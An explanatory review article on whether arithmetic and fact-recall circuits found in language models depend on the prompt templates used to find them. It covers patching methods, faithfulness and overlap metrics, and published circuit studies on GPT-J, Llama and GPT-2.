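# Do arithmetic and fact-recall circuits in language models depend on the prompt templates used to find them?

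## Circuits, prompt templates and the tests of whether a circuit carries over

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A capable model completes "44 + 22 =" with 66 and "The capital of France is" with Paris. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out which computations inside the model produce such answers. They usually explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small part of the model that they think produces it.

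Researchers have mostly used very uniform prompts to find the circuits for arithmetic and fact recall. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found their addition circuits with 1,000 problems of the form "Compute: 47 + 63 =". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, studied knowledge of capitals with 190 prompts of the form "Tirana, the capital of". People also ask models for sums and facts in words, in code, in other languages and with longer numbers. Finding a circuit on one form of prompt doesn't establish whether the model uses the same circuit on the others.

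### The parts of a language model

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or numbers. The splits vary between models, and this matters a good deal for arithmetic. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models keeps most two- and three-digit numbers whole, while those of OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B do not.

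For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In each layer, the model's parts take this list as input and add their output to it. Because these outputs add up, any part can affect any later part, even one many layers away.

Those parts are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. For example, in "44 + 22 =", heads can bring to the "=" position what earlier layers computed at the positions of 44 and 22. An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number, its activation, which determines how strongly the neuron contributes to the block's output. Researchers also use "activation" more loosely for the output of any part. A "component" is an attention head or a whole MLP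 block, not a single neuron. The five main models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 components, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token according to the model.

Some circuits are lists of components or neurons, while others also specify edges, the connections that carry one part's output into another's input. Even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 edges between its components by Hanna and colleagues' count.

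### How researchers find a circuit

For example, the clean prompt might be "44 + 22 =", with the answer 66, and the corrupted prompt "44 - 22 =", with the answer 22. The two prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in exactly one. Researchers commonly measure the behaviour by the logit difference, which here is the logit of 66 minus the logit of 22. In this example, where all figures are invented, the logit difference is 5 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one.

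In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the output of every part. The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with that head's stored output from the corrupted run. The model recomputes everything downstream of the head using the replaced value. If the logit difference drops from 5 to 1, the head was carrying something the model needs to answer 66 instead of 22, and it gets a score of 4. If the difference stays at 5, the head scores 0. The researcher repeats this for every other part.

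One pair of prompts is weak evidence, so the researcher repeats the procedure on hundreds of pairs, averages each part's scores, and keeps the highest-ranked parts. The researcher chooses the cutoff. A common rule, described by Rai and colleagues, is to keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour on prompts held back for testing. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's behaviour with 1–2% of its edges. Li and Subramani instead found a separate circuit for each prompt, and in their main analysis kept the parts that occur in at least half of those circuits.

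The choice of corrupted prompt determines which parts of the model this procedure can find. A head that only copies the 44 to the end of the prompt has nearly the same output for "44 + 22 =" and "44 - 22 =", so patching it changes almost nothing and it scores close to zero, even if the model relies on it to add. The plus-minus pair picks out parts that respond to the operator. Rai and colleagues pair "10 + 50 =" with "27 + 13 =", which keeps the operator and changes both operands, so it picks out parts that carry the numbers. Two studies can therefore both report an addition circuit after searching for rather different parts.

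Patching every part separately is slow, since each part needs its own run of the model on each prompt. Attribution patching is a fast approximation that scores all parts at once. It uses the gradient, a quantity that indicates how much the logit difference would change if a given activation changed by a tiny amount. Write z for a part's activation on the clean prompt, z′ for its activation on the corrupted prompt and g for the gradient on the clean prompt. Then

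estimated effect of patching = (z′ − z) · g

In a hypothetical example, if an activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, and the gradient is 1.5, the estimate is (1 − 3) × 1.5 = −3, so patching should lower the logit difference by about 3. Estimating the effects of all edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of how many edges the model has.

The formula can give a score near zero to a part that matters, because the gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change to an activation. That effect can be zero even when the full swap from z to z′ would have a large effect. To address this, Hanna and colleagues use EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points on a straight line between the two prompts' token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the model's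 input. They found that five points were enough. On the six tasks they tried, EAP-IG gave circuits at least as good as the simpler formula's, though circuits from full activation patching were still sometimes better than both.

### Faithfulness and overlap

Once there is a circuit, the researcher has to check that it does the job. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is switched off or replaced. In the notation of Rai and colleagues,

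faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which activations from the corrupted prompt have replaced everything. With the invented figures from above, the full model has a logit difference of 5 and the empty circuit −3. If the circuit alone reaches 3.4, its faithfulness is (3.4 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.8.

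The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Models contain parts that reduce the logit difference, and a circuit that omits them can reach a difference of 6, for example, which gives 9/8, or about 1.13. A circuit can also do worse than no circuit. If the parts it keeps drive the difference down to −4 when separated from the rest of the model, the score is −1/8. And if the model's logit difference is nearly the same on the clean and corrupted prompts, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extremely poor scores researchers sometimes see on single prompts come largely from the way the ratio works and are weak evidence about the circuit.

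A faithfulness figure also depends on what the researcher substitutes for the parts of the model outside the circuit, which may be activations from the corrupted prompt, average activations or zeros. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for circuit analysis, cites earlier work in which this choice alone reversed the ranking of discovery methods. The logit difference also compares only two tokens, so a circuit may put 66 far above 22 and still put 67 above both. For this reason, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) also reports a stricter measure, how often the circuit yields the same top token as the full model.

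A circuit can have high faithfulness even when it combines different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues built a dataset in which half the prompts were additions and half asked which object was in which box. The single circuit they found from this mixture scored 0.92 on addition, the same as a circuit found from additions alone, and 0.70 on the box prompts. However, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box prompts. Averaging had joined two quite different mechanisms, which was not apparent from the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores.

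Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number of parts that occur in either.

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60. Together they contain 140 different edges, so the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Some papers instead divide by the size of the smaller circuit, which would give 0.60 here, so overlap figures from different papers are not always comparable.

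An overlap between the circuits for two wordings of an addition prompt means little without knowing how much the circuits for addition and an unrelated task overlap, measured with the same method and the same kind of part. Chance is a poor baseline. Two random selections of 10% of a model's parts would have an overlap of about 0.05, but Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG circuits of components for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, largely because the same MLP blocks appeared in all of them. Circuits for the same task, found with two different attribution methods, overlapped by only 0.23. The comparison also needs a noise floor, the difference expected when only the sample of prompts changes. Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still be unfaithful.

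### Why researchers use templates, and what templates leave untested

A template is a fixed sentence or expression with slots that researchers fill with different numbers or names to generate many prompts. Examples are "[number] + [number] =" and "The capital of [country] is". In the fact "The capital of France is Paris", researchers usually call France the subject, capital-of the relation and Paris the object. A fact-recall template like this one fixes the relation and varies the subject.

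Prompts can differ from a template in wording, format or content. A rephrasing changes the wording but keeps the question, format and answer the same, as with "What is the sum of 44 and 22?" and "How much is 44 plus 22?" Format is the way a problem is written, whether in digits, in number words, as a word problem or as code. Changes in content include using larger operands or a different relation.

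The main technical reason for using templates is that they align the prompts. If every prompt has the form "44 + 22 =", the second operand is always the third token, and researchers can average what happens there across the dataset. Without alignment, they usually add up each part's scores over all positions, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of this cancellation in GPT-2 small, on a task of working out who receives a gift. When they let scores cancel, 17.1% of the top-ranked 1% of edges changed, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. On another task, scoring positions separately gave similarly faithful circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

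But aligned prompts can't distinguish a head that attends to the second operand wherever it appears from one that always attends to the token before the equals sign. In "44 + 22 =", both heads attend to "22", and they behave identically on every prompt in the dataset. Telling them apart requires a prompt with the operand in a different position. Haklay and colleagues observe that "realistic datasets are not nearly this templatic". *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models check arithmetic, partly solves the problem by giving corresponding elements in different templates a shared label, so that the result of a sum counts as the same position whether it is the thirteenth token or the sixteenth.

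Single-token answers are also convenient because the researcher can read the model's response from a single set of logits instead of following it digit by digit. Rai and colleagues restricted both operands and results to single tokens, and so ran their arithmetic experiments only on a Llama model. This restriction excludes longer sums and models whose tokenizers split numbers up. It can also reduce the variety of answers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applied it to whole-number division and ran out of new answers at about 96 for problems in symbols and about 164 for word problems. A circuit found with such data may apply mainly to small quotients rather than to division in general.

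Attribution patching subtracts activations position by position, so, as Seth and colleagues explain, the clean and corrupted prompts must have the same number of tokens and the answer must fall at the same position in both. Their software discards pairs that do not line up by default. Matching pairs are easy to make from a template, since replacing France with Japan leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. A country whose name takes three tokens has fewer possible partners and may be dropped from the dataset for that reason alone. Natural questions often have no partner of equal length, so they are left out of the data used to find the circuit.

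Finally, researchers keep only tasks or prompts on which the model already does well. This is reasonable, because there is little point in looking for the mechanism of a behaviour the model does not show. Hanna and colleagues dropped prompts on which GPT-2 small barely preferred the right category for a word, leaving 198. But the filter leaves open whether the circuit fails or is never used when the model gets a problem wrong. It can also select different problems for different wordings. Rai and colleagues recorded 85.0% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions of the form "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" and 17.2% on "How much is 20 plus 40?". The way the model's tokenizer splits numbers makes these figures harder to interpret, but with a gap this large, a study comparing circuits across wordings could easily end up comparing them on different sums.

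These requirements are now built into the tools. Before circuit discovery begins, Seth and colleagues' software can grade a dataset green, yellow or red on checks that include equal token counts, single-token answers and whether the model answers correctly often enough. A red grade means the dataset is unsuitable. The checks protect the quality of the circuits, but they also discourage researchers from using the prompts that would show how widely those circuits apply.

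### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Suppose a researcher has found an addition circuit using the prompt "44 + 22 =" and wants to know whether the model uses the same mechanism for "Ann has 44 apples and buys 22 more. Now she has". This question can be read in at least three ways, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

A circuit may be said to carry over if the same heads, MLP blocks or neurons matter for both prompts. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, shows that this is hard to define across different models, because the first head of a layer need not do the same work in each. Within one model this problem does not arise, because a given head is the same head whatever the prompt. But an MLP block has thousands of neurons, so two prompts can rely on the same block for unrelated purposes. Li and Subramani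 likewise conclude from their overlap results that shared components need not reflect a shared algorithm.

It may be about information, meaning that in both cases some head delivers the number 22 to the final position in a form that later parts can use. Different heads could do this for different prompts. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model has to associate objects with boxes. Some prompts state that an object is in a box, and others state that it is put there. The circuits for these two kinds of prompt had little overlap in one group of heads. Yet when the researchers patched heads from one circuit into the other, one group at a time, patching that group gave the highest accuracy, which suggests that the different heads did much the same work.

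The claim may instead be about the procedure, meaning how the model gets the answer. A model might add the units, carry and then add the tens. It might also combine rough cues, with one part favouring answers in the sixties and another favouring answers that end in 6. Both procedures lead to 66, so we can't tell from correct answers alone which one the model used. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) calls agreement of outputs on a finite set of inputs the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because infinitely many algorithms meet it. The procedural reading is the strongest of the three, and it is usually what people mean when they say that a model "does addition" in a certain way.

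### Three tests

To test whether a circuit carries over, researchers can rerun the discovery method on the new prompts and measure how much the resulting circuit overlaps with the old one, which tests whether the parts are the same. They can also keep the old circuit, switch off everything outside it and measure its faithfulness on the new prompts, which tests whether the old parts are enough there. Or they can use activation transfer, copying activations from a run on a prompt in one format into a run on a prompt in another, which tests whether those activations have the same function in both. Activation transfer comes closest to showing what information passes between the parts, but none of the tests directly shows the procedure the circuit carries out, so researchers have to infer it from what the individual parts do.

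## The published arithmetic and fact-recall circuits and the prompts behind them

The circuits that later studies have tested on new prompts come mainly from five papers published between February 2022 and February 2025. Three explain how models do arithmetic, and two explain how they recall facts. The models they study are small and old by today's standards. All five papers include GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, which makes their claims easier to compare.

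### Operands carried to the last token

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) is the earliest of the three arithmetic accounts and covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Hanna, Liu and Variengien also traced a circuit in GPT-2 that year, but for judging whether one number is greater than another.

Their prompts were more varied than those of the two arithmetic papers that followed. They used six templates for addition. Four were questions: "How much is 44 plus 22?", "What is 44 plus 22?", "What is the result of 44 plus 22?" and "What is the sum of 44 and 22?" The other two were "The sum of 44 and 22 is" and "44 + 22 =". Each of the other operations had six similar templates. They put two solved examples of the same operation before every problem, because GPT-J does poorly without them. Operands and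 results ran from 1 to 300, since the tokenizer splits larger numbers.

For each template and operation, the researchers made 50 pairs of prompts that differed only in the operands. They then patched the output of one MLP block or one layer's attention, at one token position, from the first prompt into the second. They scored the result with

effect = ½ · [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

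where r is the answer to the first prompt, r′ is the answer to the second, and P and P\* are the model's probabilities before and after patching. Suppose that patching raises the probability of r from 0.05 to 0.20 and lowers that of r′ from 0.60 to 0.30. The first fraction is then 3, the second is 1, and the effect is 2.

In GPT-J, large effects appeared in the first MLP block at the operand tokens, and in attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLP blocks around layer 20 at the last token. Stolfo and colleagues therefore proposed that early layers process each operand at its own position, attention carries the operands to the last token, and the late MLP blocks there produce the result.

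Changing the operands usually changes the result too, so large effects alone don't show which parts of the model carry the operands and which carry the result. The researchers therefore also paired prompts with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, so that patching between them changed the operands but left the result at 32. Attention had a similar profile across layers as before, again peaking at layer 13. The MLP blocks around layer 20 lost most of their effect, as expected if they contribute the result. The researchers also calculated how much of the total effect of all MLP blocks, on a logarithmic scale, came from those in the second half of the model at the last token. That share fell from 40.2% to 4.4% when the result stayed the same.

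This is a well-designed control, and the pattern held in three other models. The share fell from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B, from 36.1% to 7.5% in LLaMA 7B, and from 33.5% to 7.4% in Goat, a version of LLaMA with further training on arithmetic. But the LLaMA and Goat tests used only problems with one-digit answers, because LLaMA's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token.

They also tested prompts outside their main templates. When they replaced digits with number words in GPT-J, the late MLP blocks accounted for 27.8% of the effect, which fell to 4.5% when the result was held fixed. Problems with three operands were harder to study because the models could barely do them. Pythia 2.8B got 0.9% right, and the late MLP blocks accounted for 13.5% of the effect. After fine-tuning, its accuracy rose to 39.7% and the blocks' share to 24.7%. This is some evidence that the late blocks matter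 when the model can do the task, although fine-tuning may also have created mechanisms that the original model lacked.

Two further comparisons tested whether the pattern was specific to arithmetic. In the first, the prompts stated how many of two kinds of object Paul has and asked for one of the numbers, so the model only had to copy a number from the text. The late MLP blocks' share was 8.7% on these prompts and 4.2% on prompts about facts.

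The most direct evidence about format came from a finer comparison at layer 19 of GPT-J. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 dimensions of the MLP block's output, which they call neurons, and took the top 400 for each task. The lists for arithmetic with digits and with number words shared 50% of their entries. The lists for arithmetic and number copying shared 22% or 23%, and the lists for arithmetic and fact recall shared no more than the 9.8% expected by chance. The 50% is the number of shared entries divided by 400, so it corresponds to a Jaccard index of 200/600, or 0.33. The operands only went up to 20 because GPT-J's tokenizer splits longer number words.

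So the original paper already contains a sign that the model uses partly different neurons for different formats. The six templates provide less evidence about the effect of rewording than one might expect, because the researchers reported effects for each operation but not for each template. An average over six wordings can look the same whether or not the model treats them alike.

### A bag of heuristics

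Stolfo and colleagues had located the part of the model where the result appears, but had not explained how MLP blocks compute 66 from 44 and 22. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied single neurons to find out how. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama3-8B and repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

They used a much barer prompt of four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =", with no instruction or solved examples. They left out the examples so that the circuit would not include parts that only process them. Operands ran from 0 to 300, and every result had to be a single token. For each of the four operations, they used 100 problems to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, all of which the model solved.

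The circuit they found in Llama3-8B consists of all the MLP blocks and six attention heads for each operation except multiplication, which needs 20. When they replaced all other activations with their averages, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. Three of the heads serve all four operations. The head in layer 16 copies the first operand to the last position, the one in layer 2 copies the operator, and the one in layer 15 copies the second operand. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the activations at each layer and position. These succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, which agrees well with Stolfo and colleagues' account.

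The circuit needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, to stay active in the middle and late MLP blocks. Plotting these neurons' activations against the two operands showed that many respond to simple numerical patterns. Nikankin and colleagues call these pattern-responsive neurons heuristic neurons and distinguish five types.

| Type | The neuron is active when | Example |
|---|---|---|
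| Range | an operand or the result lies within an interval | the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder | the result is divisible by 8 |
| Pattern | the digits of an operand or the result fit a template | the hundreds digit is 1 and the units digit is 2 |
| Identical operands | both operands are equal | in subtraction, such a neuron promotes 0 |
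| Multi-result | the result belongs to a small set, in division only | the result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Nikankin and colleagues used the logit lens to see which tokens a neuron promotes. This method converts the neuron's output vector, the fixed list of numbers that its activation scales, directly into logits. Some neurons promote plausible answers for the pattern that activates them, so they contribute to the answer directly. The researchers call these direct heuristics. Neurons that depend on only one operand often promote no sensible answer. The researchers think these neurons supply features to later layers and call them indirect heuristics.

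The researchers sorted the neurons with an automatic rule. If 1,000 problems fit a pattern, for example, the rule takes the 1,000 problems on which the neuron is most active, or contributes most to the right answer, and assigns the label if at least 600 of them fit. A neuron can have several labels. The rule labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. That figure is less impressive because the rule tries a long list of intervals, remainders and digit patterns, which the researchers drew up after looking at the neurons.

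### One sum, neuron by neuron

Nikankin and colleagues list four example neurons for addition in Llama3-8B. The neurons' labels can be used to predict which of them should be active for a sum such as "42 + 212 =", whose answer is 254, but their activity does not match the labels perfectly.

The first MLP block adds features to each number separately. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, so it should be active for 212 and inactive for 42. Attention heads then move both operands and the plus sign to the last position. In layer 16, neuron 10226 has a label for a first operand between 0 and 50, which fits 42. In layer 17, neuron 1463 has labels for operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, which fits both numbers. Nine of the ten number tokens it promotes most end in 2. This does not favour the correct sum, 254, so the neuron presumably contributes indirectly.

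Neuron 9208 in layer 31, the last layer, does promote the answer. It has labels for results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with 5 as the middle digit. The ten number tokens it promotes most are 250 to 259.

This neuron can't distinguish 254 from its neighbours. But if it adds 1 to the logits of all ten numbers, and another neuron adds 0.8 to every number ending in 4, then 254 gains 1.8, 255 gains 1 and 264 gains 0.8. With hundreds of such neurons, the right answer can end up with the highest logit even though no single neuron has computed it. If the second operand changes from 212 to 222, the answer becomes 264, and a different neuron in layer 31, labelled for results ending in 64, should become active. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". The rules involve no carrying and apply in no fixed order.

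The main evidence comes from switching neurons off. When the researchers disabled all neurons of one type, such as those for an even first operand, accuracy on the problems that fit the pattern fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and by less on other problems. They then chose neurons for each problem separately, using only the neurons' labels, the operands and the correct answer. Disabling these reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons whose labels did not fit the problem, so the labels are probably not arbitrary. The effect was strongest in Llama3-70B and weaker in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

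The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. Nikankin and colleagues consider this weaker push the main reason for the errors.

They also compared the important neurons for each pair of operations and found an average Jaccard index of 0.54, so they treated addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four separate circuits at the neuron level. They did not test other wordings or formats. They warn that a model whose tokenizer splits numbers into digits might lead to different conclusions, because the procedures people use for sums also depend on separating the digits.

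### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed something closer to an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The prompt for GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B was "Output ONLY a number." followed by the sum, as in "44+22=". The prompt for Llama3.1-8B was "The following is a correct addition problem." with the sum on a new line. They first tried the sum alone, but got significantly better answers with the extra sentence.

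They claim that the model represents a number a by a straight line and several circles together:

B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … ] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry grows steadily with a. Each cosine and sine pair places a on a circle and returns to the same point every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The researchers call the version with four circles a generalized helix. A matrix fitted to the model's activations maps these nine values onto directions in the residual stream.

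On circles, addition becomes rotation, which is why the method is called the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small models. On the circle with T = 10, the number 44 lies 0.4 of a turn from the start and 22 lies 0.2 of a turn from it. These add up to 0.6, the position of every number ending in 6. On the circle with T = 100, the positions are 0.44 and 0.22, which add up to 0.66. But 66 and 166 lie at the same point on all four circles, so the model needs the straight line or something else to distinguish them. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found neurons whose outputs repeat every 200 numbers, and suggest that these may help.

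In GPT-J, the procedure has the following steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last token.
3. MLP blocks 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. MLP blocks 19 to 27 and a few more heads turn this helix into logits for the answer.

To test the representation, the researchers ran the model on a sum with a different first operand and, at that operand's token, inserted the fitted helix's prediction for a. If the helix contains the information the model uses, the logit of a + b should rise. It rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation. An approximation using the nine directions along which the activations vary most reached 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms reached 3.09. The helix also outperformed the nine directions on numbers left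 out of the fitting. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no effect on the logit, so the formula isn't so flexible that it fits any data.

The third step is the weakest part of the argument. Moving from two helices to their sum could rely on the identity

cos(x + y) = cos(x)·cos(y) − sin(x)·sin(y)

but Kantamneni and Tegmark were unable to isolate this calculation in the model. They showed that the MLP blocks in question receive helices for a and b and give out something that resembles the helix for a + b. How the blocks do this remains a hypothesis.

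Beyond the main prompt, they tested only the representation, not the whole circuit. In GPT-J they tried the helix on five other tasks: subtracting 23, whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, finding the remainder after division by 2, and solving x − a = 0. It had some effect on all five, but did worse than the nine-direction approximation on division, multiplication and the equation. They conclude that numbers have additional structure that other tasks may use. They also found a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J represents numbers, and give this as a reason for using only two-digit operands. The restriction is sensible, but it leaves open whether the same steps apply to 144 + 122.

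The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B. The helix for a + b explained less of what happens at the last token than it did in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, and say the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble".

### Where the arithmetic accounts agree

The three papers locate arithmetic in similar layers. In GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues found that attention mattered most in layers 11 to 18 and that the result appeared at layers 19 and 20. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the MLP blocks start writing the answer at layer 19. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer from layer 17 onwards. Because each paper used a different set of prompts, their agreement is modest evidence that the broad route from operands to answer does not depend on one template.

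The papers disagree about the procedure, though perhaps less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron that responds whenever the result ends in 6 a pattern heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the circle with T = 10. Both descriptions can be true of the same neuron. The papers differ on whether the neurons share one organized representation or merely add up unrelated rules. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as part of a wider collection of heuristics. Their best evidence comes from Llama3 models, whereas the best evidence for the Clock comes from GPT-J, so the models may also differ.

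Differences between the prompts make the comparison even harder. GPT-J solved 69.3% of additions with Stolfo and colleagues' prompts, which included two solved examples, and 80.5% with Kantamneni and Tegmark's, which included an instruction and used operands below 100. It solved 23% with Nikankin and colleagues' bare prompts and operands up to 300. Nikankin and colleagues kept only the problems the model solved, so their findings about addition in GPT-J describe a minority of cases.

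### Tracing a fact to the subject's last token

For fact recall, the starting point is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It mainly studies GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 facts that the model recalls correctly. One prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". The paper takes its facts and templates from its own dataset, CounterFact, which has 21,919 records, 645 for each of about 34 relations. Each prompt consists of a template followed by any text the model generated before the correct answer.

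Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. The model first processes the prompt normally. In a second run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer identify the subject. In a third run, they keep the noise but restore one internal activation from the normal run, and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

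On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the full residual stream at the subject's last token, around layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. The researchers then restored MLP and attention outputs separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

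In another test, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at an early layer while holding the later MLP blocks at the subject's last token to their outputs from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer worked. Holding attention to its noisy-run outputs instead had no comparable effect. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers receive a representation of the subject and add stored properties of it, which attention in later layers then copies to the end of the prompt.

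To test this, they tried to change facts by editing a single MLP block. They treat its second weight matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token. The value v is an output vector that makes the model give a chosen false answer, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the matrix so that

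W′k = v

while altering its outputs for other keys as little as possible. They averaged k over 50 short random texts placed before the subject, so the edit does not depend on a single context.

The edits provide the paper's main check on wording. The researchers edited 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL and tested each edit on the two rephrased prompts that CounterFact includes for each record. The new answer was more probable than the true one on 96.4% of the rephrased prompts, up from 24.7% before the edit. For similar subjects, whose facts should have stayed the same, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1%. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest effects.

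These are strong results, and they would be surprising if the chosen block had nothing to do with recalling facts. They show that changing this block affects the answer under several wordings, but the researchers did not report whether causal tracing finds the same blocks for each wording. A large enough change to a block might also override a fact that the model normally retrieves elsewhere. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing both where the model says the Space Needle is and what it names as the iconic landmark in Seattle takes two edits.

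Meng and colleagues also repeated causal tracing with other kinds of noise and on models from GPT-2 Medium to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The general pattern held, though attention at the subject's last token played a larger part in the early layers of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. They also found individual facts for which the last token was not decisive, exceptions that are not visible in an average over 1,000 facts. For "Windows Media Player", the important token was "Windows", and for the place of death of Madame de Montesson it was mainly "Madame".

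### Fact recall in three stages

Causal tracing locates important information but doesn't follow it from there to the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the information reaches the answer in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and in GPT-J. They used 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly. They describe recall in three stages, using the example "Beats Music is owned by" and the answer "Apple".

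In the first stage, subject enrichment, early MLP blocks add information about the company at the last token of "Beats Music". This can include many attributes that the prompt doesn't ask about. In the second stage, relation propagation, attention carries information from the words "is owned by" to the last token of the prompt. In the final stage, attribute extraction, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation information to pick out the matching attribute of the subject, and so promote "Apple".

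Geva and colleagues tested the order of events by blocking the last token's attention to chosen words, within a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does. They report that this order held whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence, which matters because word order could easily have produced such a result in a left-to-right model.

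To measure enrichment, they converted the activation at the subject's last token into vocabulary tokens and took the 50 highest-ranked. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the level at other positions. In GPT-2, the best of the subject's initial token embeddings averaged only 19.3%. Appearing in a Wikipedia paragraph about the subject is a loose test of whether a word is one of its attributes, but the increase across layers is clear. They also switched off different parts of the model, and the results suggested that the early MLP blocks were the main source of the enrichment.

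Geva and colleagues observed extraction in only about 70% of predictions, and found that the attention heads responsible often store links between subjects and attributes in their weights. Meng and colleagues instead proposed that middle MLP blocks hold the fact and attention only copies it. In both accounts, the model gathers information about the subject at the subject's last token.

Stolfo and colleagues provide a partial check with other prompts. To compare arithmetic with fact recall, they used six relations from an existing benchmark, with templates such as "The capital of [subject] is" and "[subject] was born in". In GPT-J, the largest MLP effects again appeared in early layers at the subject's tokens.

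Later work has qualified both accounts. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall in terms of additive mechanisms. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP blocks are important for recall in GPT-type models, but finds that recall depends more on attention in Qwen models. If so, some of what researchers learned from GPT-2 and GPT-J applies only to GPT-type models, whatever the prompt.

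### What the studies held fixed

All five papers used English prompts or bare symbols. All except Stolfo and colleagues explicitly restricted their main experiments to prompts that the model completed correctly. When researchers varied the wording or the relation, they mostly averaged over the variants. The comparison of digits with number words came closest to finding the important parts of the model separately for two forms of the same question.

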